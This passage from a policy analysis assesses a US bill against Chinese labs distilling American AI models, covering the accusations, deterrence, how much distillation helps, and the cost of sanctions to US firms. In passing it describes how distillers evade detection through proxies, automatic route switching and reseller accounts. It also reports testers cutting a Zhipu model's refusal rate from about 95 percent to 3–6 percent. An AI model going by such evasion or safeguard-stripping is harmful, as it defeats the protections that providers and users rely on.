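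Wire fraud may fit better. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the liar did not intend to cause a financial loss. A lab seems to do something similar when it hides its identity to buy from a company that would otherwise refuse to sell to it. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the lab obtained "property" and which people at the lab were responsible.

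In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize computer fraud and wire fraud cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). That order concerns criminals who use AI to break into computers, not firms that copy AI models.

### The companies' own claims

An American developer can close a distiller's accounts without going to court. Suing is harder because the party that accepted the terms may be a reseller using a false name, and the developer would have to calculate what the copying cost it. A judgment against DeepSeek might be impossible to collect in China, but one against Alibaba could be worth more because Alibaba has substantial business abroad.

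A court might also refuse to enforce the terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X Corp.'s claims against the data-scraping company Bright Data, partly because the claims conflicted with copyright law. Copyright doesn't offer much help either, since American law generally protects only works with a human author.

### The April memo and the diplomatic messages

On April 23, 2026, the day after the committee approved H.R. 8283, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo on distillation, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists its four commitments:

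- tell American AI companies about the attackers' tactics and identities
- help the companies coordinate against attacks
- develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping attacks
- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memo created no penalty. It acknowledged that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, although they perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. Michael Kratsios, the office's director, wrote on X that the attackers used "tens of thousands of proxies".

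The next day, the State Department sent a cable to its posts worldwide. *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reported that the cable told diplomats to raise concerns about distillation with foreign governments, and that a separate message went to Beijing. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, none of which immediately responded to requests for comment (Satter, 2026).

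The Chinese embassy had already called the White House's accusations "baseless allegations". China's Foreign Ministry said the United States was smearing the achievements of Chinese AI, SecurityWeek reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as a sign that later export controls and sanctions would target models and algorithms more directly.

In June, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies against threats that include "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may involve shared intelligence, joint exercises that test a company's defenses, and help with vetting staff.

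### The Entity List additions that the White House held back

The best evidence of why penalties had not followed came the same month. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the case against DeepSeek was that it had contributed to China's military and intelligence services, so it did not depend on copying.

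The administration therefore had both the legal power to list DeepSeek and the agencies' approval. But an analyst had told O'Brien in April that Trump might not want to upset President Xi before a planned visit to Beijing in May (*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*).

### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Without more detail, this is weak evidence of theft, because a model can pick up another model's traits from AI-written text on the public web.

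The next day, Kratsios made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model it had released a week earlier. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between different ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. Moonshot did not respond to Johnson before publication.

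Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X, pointing out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that a model's output is not copyrighted. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) found researchers divided over whether the timing made the alleged theft possible.

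Xian's argument shows that Moonshot could not have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it does not rule out that Moonshot used them to fine-tune a model it had already mostly trained. Fine-tuning comes late in a model's development and can take days or weeks. Anthropic's announcement also dated Fable 5's launch to June 9, which would have given Moonshot about five weeks instead of two.

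China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If he was right, Commerce may have had a simpler case against Moonshot under its export rules, because it would not have needed to prove distillation.

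### The September advisory

The government published its most detailed account on September 8 in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

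The advisory lists which models some of the firms copied and what they wanted from them. For example, it says Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, which supports Kratsios's accusation. It also describes how labs switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and checked whether the answers they collected had been deliberately degraded.

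These details make the advisory more useful than the July posts, but the agencies published their conclusions without the underlying records. Some of the details also conflict. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The dozen include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates, but a company accused on this basis could fairly object.

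The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which is one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so distilling it would not be an attack under H.R. 8283.

Outsiders cannot check the agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these firms' work. Fedasiuk had argued a month earlier that distillation explained less of China's progress than many in Washington believed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but that neither its disclosures nor the agencies' measured distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

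Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's AI development came from "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

### No penalties by December

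As of mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). There is no sign that the government listed or sanctioned one for that reason in the following seven weeks.

Commerce did act against Chinese labs in another way. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The rule targets Chinese companies' computing power in general, so Commerce doesn't have to prove that anyone copied a model.

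### The antitrust problem

Distillers spread their queries across several American companies, so each company sees only part of a campaign. The September advisory urged the companies to compare what they see. NSTM-4 had promised to help them coordinate, but neither document changes antitrust law.

That law makes companies cautious about sharing information with competitors. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shared a list of suspicious customers and all refused to serve them, a rejected developer might call it an illegal boycott. Just Security argued that narrow sharing of security information would probably survive in court. But a court would judge each arrangement on its own facts, and company lawyers tend to avoid that risk.

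In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and a 2015 law gave such sharing formal protection. That protection probably does not cover distillation, because the law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service.

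The Law Reform Institute, the organization behind Just Security's article, asked the two agencies to issue a similar statement on distillation, to be followed by a law. H.R. 8283 would be an obvious place for such a provision, but neither the introduced text nor Huizenga's June version includes one. This seems a significant omission, because better detection would help even if the President never sanctioned anyone.

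### What the bill would add

| Part of the bill | Closest existing equivalent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an attack | Trade-secret and computer-fraud laws | Officials would not need to prove a secret or a crime |
| First assessment | September advisory | A 180-day deadline, and a duty to look at account sellers |
| Attackers List | Names in the advisory | A list that Commerce must maintain |
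| Reports to Congress | Annual reports on trade-secret theft | Reports on distillation even where it involves no trade secret |
| Entity List vote | Any member agency can already propose a name | A deadline for some attackers |
| Blocking sanctions | IEEPA and the 2015 cyber order | Little, unless courts read the bill as removing the need for an emergency |
| Guidance and reporting channel | The advisory's recommendations and the June partnerships | Permanent duties that a later President could not simply drop |

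The bill's definition is its largest legal change. It would let officials name a lab for breaking a ban on training competing models without having to show that the lab's conduct fell under a law on trade secrets or hacking. The reports could also matter, because an agency has more reason to get the dates right when it must present its findings to Congress, where members can ask about them, than when it issues a warning to industry.

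The compulsory vote would probably add less than it seems to. In June the agencies had already approved a listing for DeepSeek, but the White House held it back. H.R. 8283 doesn't clearly prevent that from happening again, although a public list of attackers would make it more awkward to leave them unpunished.

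## Would the bill deter copying, and at what cost to American firms?

A Chinese lab that copies Claude today risks little more than losing some accounts, which it can replace. H.R. 8283 would deter the lab only if the likely punishment outweighed the gains from copying. The bill might discourage account sellers and large companies with business abroad, but it seems unlikely to stop the labs that depend most on copying. The bill would cost the government little. The cost to American companies would depend mainly on how widely the President used blocking sanctions, because many of them now run Chinese models.

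### The case that it would deter

Just Security argued that only the government can make the consequences of copying serious enough to stop the labs. American AI companies can close accounts, but it argued that this doesn't change the labs' incentives, because they gain a lot from copying and lose little when caught.

The bill would increase the pressure on labs that copy American models in stages. Banks, investors and foreign customers might become more wary of a lab on the public list, even if no sanctions followed. The United States could then threaten to add the lab to the Entity List or impose blocking sanctions. The President could offer to hold off on sanctions if the lab ended its copying campaigns, gave up its false accounts and made commitments that the United States could verify, which he could not do if sanctions were automatic.

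This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A lab already under full sanctions has little reason to stop copying. But for the threat to work, the lab would have to believe it, and the United States would have to be able to tell whether the lab had stopped. That would be difficult because labs buy access through resellers, so a drop in suspicious traffic could mean that the lab had stopped copying or that it had found a better reseller.

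In July 2026, Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. The bill might have strengthened the American position. Beijing also encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, though its documents contain no instruction to copy American models.

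### The case that it would not

Blocking sanctions freeze property in the United States, but a lab with no American subsidiary or bank account has little there to freeze. It could still lose American cloud services and find it harder to take payment in dollars, which matters if it sells access to its models abroad. Alibaba has much more to lose because it has a large foreign business.

The companies with the most to lose from sanctions may also have the least need to copy. The technology blog Interconnected predicted that ending distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese labs. It expected independent labs to suffer most, because big technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. If that is right, Moonshot would have more reason than Alibaba to keep copying and less to fear from sanctions.

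Public accusations do not seem to have stopped Moonshot. Anthropic named it in February 2026, and the State Department warned foreign governments about it in April. If the September advisory is correct, Moonshot still went on to use a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June. Neither accusation came with a penalty, so the case is evidence that naming a lab is not enough to deter it, but it does not show whether a credible threat of sanctions would be.

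Making the threat believable is the harder problem. Just Security acknowledged the long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft and called it "a fair warning". The White House added to that history in June by holding back DeepSeek's Entity List entry after the agencies had approved it. H.R. 8283 would give the President another power he could decline to use for the same reasons.

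Penalties on particular labs also do not undo the spread of abilities that other developers have already picked up. When a lab releases a model's weights, other developers can train on that model's answers without querying Claude. Just Security cited research that found Chinese labs doing this.

American developers learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, an American lab that did the main training of its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi had learned something from Claude, some of it could have passed into Inkling. The bill would cover only the original copying from Claude.

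A lab that stopped copying could also buy training data legally. The November report by two House committees cited a Forbes estimate that American data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year selling such data to Chinese labs (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The committees cited the figure without confirming it.

### How much distillation helps Chinese labs

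How much a lab benefits from distillation affects both how hard it would be to deter and how much the United States would gain from deterring it. If distillation is the main source of a lab's progress, only a severe penalty is likely to make the lab stop. If distillation contributes little, a mild penalty might be enough, but stopping the lab would do less to protect the American lead.

People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The official may have seen intelligence that outsiders have not,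 while the other two may know more about how the labs work.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that distillation from American models has become ordinary industrial practice in China, and they don't depend on American companies' accusations. For example:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.
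- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. The plans helped to train a smaller model to organize such work.

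These papers are good evidence that the practice occurs, but not that it contributed to China's best models. The 10,750 examples in one project are also far fewer than the millions of exchanges that Anthropic reported.

#### Estimates from the volume of data

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, estimated how many tokens Anthropic's figures represent. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put Moonshot's and MiniMax's roughly 16.4 million exchanges at about 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. By comparison, one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets had 20 billion tokens.

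Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and he did not consider distillation crucial to any of the three labs' abilities at this stage of training. He said training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, so a lab has to experiment to learn which answers help.

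The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange, which Anthropic did not publish. It also covers only the traffic Anthropic caught. If the labs were querying GPT and Gemini on the same scale, the total would be much larger.

#### Estimates of the computing power saved

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a leading developer's computing power. That gap is realistic because in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

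Epoch AI studied Qwen models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Distillation reduced the computing power needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI was reluctant to rely on either result because they differed so much. In a broader comparison, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on one-sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to build it.

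From this evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation probably makes a lab's computing power go several times as far, but not ten times. If it went three times as far, a lab with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power could compete as if it had about three-tenths. That would be a large benefit, but the lab would still be far behind Anthropic.

How much a student model benefits also depends on its size. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition after training on R1's outputs, close to R1's own 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. A lab therefore still needs chips to train and run a large student model, and American export controls can restrict its access to them.

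#### What distillation is used for

In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert wrote that labs mainly use distillation to start fine-tuning, often with about a million prompts. It helps most when a model moves into a new field, such as advanced physics, where the lab has few good examples. The lab then has to do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. As labs put more of their effort into that stage, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance.

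Lambert also thought that Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The September advisory reached the opposite conclusion about K3, without publishing the evidence.

Other specialists largely agree with Lambert about the overall effect. Beren Millidge (2026), an AI researcher, wrote that distillation is an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Fedasiuk attributed the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expected that ending distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese labs.

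Tests on finished models might eventually show more clearly whether one model learned from another. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) used a statistical method to look for signs of this. It ranked o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the possible teachers for R1. R1 may therefore have learned from o1, which would fit OpenAI's accusation. But QwQ is an open-weight model that anyone may train on, and the researchers warned that leading models often build on one another in ways their method does not separate.

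Public evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese labs a useful amount of time and computing power but does not explain most of their progress. Stopping it completely would probably widen the American lead somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A change of a month or two would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

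### What happened to Zhipu

Zhipu's case is a rough test of one of the bill's penalties, placement on the Entity List. The Wire China (2025) reported that the US government listed the company in January 2025, citing ties to the Chinese military that Zhipu denied.

It is unclear how much the listing has hurt Zhipu. It probably made good chips scarcer or more expensive for the company, whose computing budget in 2025 was small by American standards. Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's founders, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening, a remark Epoch AI quoted in April 2026. But other Chinese labs also had trouble getting chips under the general export controls, so the listing did not cause all of Zhipu's difficulties.

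Zhipu has still kept releasing strong models. Besides GLM-5.2, it released a model that the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Bot Mutiny reported from the same investigation that the model at first refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but that testers reduced this to between 3 and 6 percent at an estimated cost of $4,400.

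The listing also did not stop Zhipu from using American models, if the September advisory correctly includes it among the six distillers. The listing may even have made copying more attractive. Lambert described access to a leading American model as a substitute for computing power, and much easier to obtain than thousands of smuggled chips. A lab that loses access to chips therefore has more reason to open false accounts.

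Zhipu is only one company, and nobody knows what it would have built without the restrictions. The government listed it for military ties, so Zhipu had no reason to think that stopping distillation would get it off the list. A threat to list a company unless it stops distilling might work better. Still, Zhipu's record gives little reason to expect the Entity List to stop a lab from developing or copying advanced models.

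### What the Congressional Budget Office measured

The Congressional Budget Office estimated on May 28 that the new work would cost $35 million through 2031, which Congress would have to provide separately. That is about $7 million a year for work requiring five full-time employees, so most of the money would presumably pay for the online systems that collect and share information about attacks.

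The Congressional Budget Office also expected the Commerce Department to deny more export licenses and the government to collect a few more fines. It thought that penalties for breaking export and sanctions laws would affect "very few additional people and entities", which is not an estimate of how many companies use Chinese models. It expected the net effect on the deficit to be less than $500,000 through 2036.

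The bill would require American businesses to monitor and report on more foreign transactions, block some property, and give up some dealings that are now legal. The Congressional Budget Office expected the cost to businesses, including any income or profit lost because of the bill, to fall well below $214 million a year, the 2026 threshold for the private sector under the law on such mandates.

The estimate is reasonable if the government sanctions a few small labs and account sellers. It counts only the bill's additional effect, and the President can already sanction many of the same targets. But it does not predict which labs he would block or what would happen if he blocked a popular one.

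The forecast depends heavily on the choice of target. If, hypothetically, 500 American companies each lost $500,000 in profit because they had to replace a blocked lab's model, the total would be $250 million, above the threshold. The estimate also came out almost six months before the House committees published details of how American companies use Chinese models.

The estimate also doesn't include a value for any copying that the bill prevents, or for Chinese retaliation. Semafor reported that Beijing has vowed to retaliate if the United States sanctions Chinese AI companies. Retaliation could hurt American firms that have nothing to do with AI.

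### The companies that would have to comply

An Entity List entry would require American cloud companies, model platforms and firms that resell access to AI models to check their customers more carefully. For example, a cloud company might need to find out whether a new customer in Singapore belongs to a listed lab in Beijing. The cloud company would face much the same difficulty as Anthropic, because the customer might use a false name or a reseller.

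Blocking would reach further, since a platform that hosts a lab's models might have to close the lab's account, and banks and payment companies would have to stop its transactions. Companies often avoid more business than sanctions require, because they can face civil penalties even for unintentional violations. Industry groups complained early about H.R. 8283's burden on cloud companies. Just Security, which supports the bill's approach, called these concerns legitimate.

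The companies that use Chinese models are a larger and less obvious group. The two House committees examined three of them as examples, and Bot Mutiny summarized what they found:

| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant for about 80,000 customer interactions a day; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot model | The basis of Composer 2, the main model of its own in the coding tool Cursor |
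| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various uses, each family costing at least $5,000 to run |

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with the Chinese labs or had paid them, according to Bot Mutiny. Airbnb's models run on servers in the United States. The committees did not appear to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

Wider use of Chinese models is hard to measure because a company can download one without telling anyone. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a developer may download a model many times or never use it.

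American firms turn to Chinese models mainly because they are cheaper. According to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, the American startup Lindy saved millions of dollars by moving all its traffic to DeepSeek's V4, which its founder described as ten times cheaper. Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of more than two dozen people. Quality can also matter. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's technology chief had called a Moonshot model both better and cheaper.

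American alternatives exist, but the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the most recent comparison the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Nearly 200 American startups warned that broad restrictions could raise their costs and strengthen the large sellers of closed models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Complaints from those large companies helped inspire the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has opposed a blanket ban on open models and favored controls based on a model's abilities and risk of misuse.

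H.R. 8283 contains no such ban. It would affect these users only through penalties on a model's developer.

### An American company whose supplier is punished

A hypothetical software company in Denver answers customer questions for small retailers. It downloaded a Chinese lab's open-weight model for free, adapted it, and runs it on American servers for $20,000 a month. It also pays the lab a small fee to try its newest model through an API.

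The government first puts the lab on the Entity List, then blocks its property. The two steps would affect the Denver company differently:

| Activity | After the Entity List entry | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Running the copy it already has | Allowed | Disputed |
| Downloading a new free version | Allowed | Disputed |
| Paying to use the lab's API | Generally allowed, though sending unpublished technology could require a license | Prohibited |
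| Giving the lab private technical help | Could require a license | Prohibited |
| Negotiating a commercial license for the model | Generally allowed | Prohibited |

The Entity List entry would change little for the Denver company, because it restricts what Americans send to the lab and the company mostly receives things from the lab. The company's customers might still worry that blocking would come next and ask it to change models. They could do the same as soon as the lab appeared on the public Attackers List.

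After the lab was blocked, the company would clearly have to stop paying it, but it is much less clear whether the company could keep running the free model. Sanctions rules define property broadly enough to include copyrights and contracts, so the government could argue that the company was using the lab's property under the lab's license. The company could reply that its dealings with the lab ended when it downloaded the model, and that the lab gets nothing from its continued use.

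The company could also argue that a published model is exempt, because IEEPA does not let the President restrict trade in "informational materials" such as publications and films. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exemption when they stopped the government from restricting TikTok. A court might agree, but model weights are also working software, so the company could not count on winning.

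Licenses that require payment would make things worse for an American company using a blocked lab's model. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that needed such an agreement with a blocked lab could not get one without the U.S. government's permission.

If the Denver company's lawyers told it to stop at once, it might switch to an American closed model while it adapted another open model. At Lindy's tenfold price difference, the company's monthly bill would rise from $20,000 to $200,000, adding $1.08 million over six months. Many companies would pay much less. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

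### How the government could limit the harm

The Treasury could avoid most of this cost by issuing a general license, which lets anyone carry on a specified activity without applying individually. The license could let Americans keep running models they had downloaded before the sanctions, provided they paid the lab nothing. It could also let them download security fixes, because the sanctions might otherwise leave American companies running software with known flaws.

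Such a license would weaken the sanctions only slightly. The lab earns nothing directly from the Denver company's free copy, though the model's popularity may help it find paying customers. The Treasury could still prohibit new paid contracts.

The Treasury could set a wind-down period for activities that had to end. Six months would match DoorDash's longest estimate and give the Denver company time to test a replacement. Payments to the lab could stop sooner, because a company can usually cancel an API subscription much faster than it can rebuild a product.

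The Commerce Department could do something similar with the Entity List by explaining which dealings need a license and which applications it expects to approve. It could also name a listed lab's known affiliates, so that cloud companies would not each have to investigate them.

Just Security recommended general licenses, wind-down periods and careful license policies, but H.R. 8283 requires none of them. Congress could direct the Treasury to decide, before a blocking order takes effect, how the order would affect existing users. The Treasury could avoid revealing the target in advance by preparing a standard license for open-weight models and publishing it with the first sanctions.

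The government could also begin with resellers of false Claude accounts. Few American companies depend on them, so blocking one would cause little disruption. Other resellers could take its place, but they might charge more or refuse the largest orders if they thought they could be blocked too. That would make copying more expensive without forcing Airbnb or DoorDash to replace a model.
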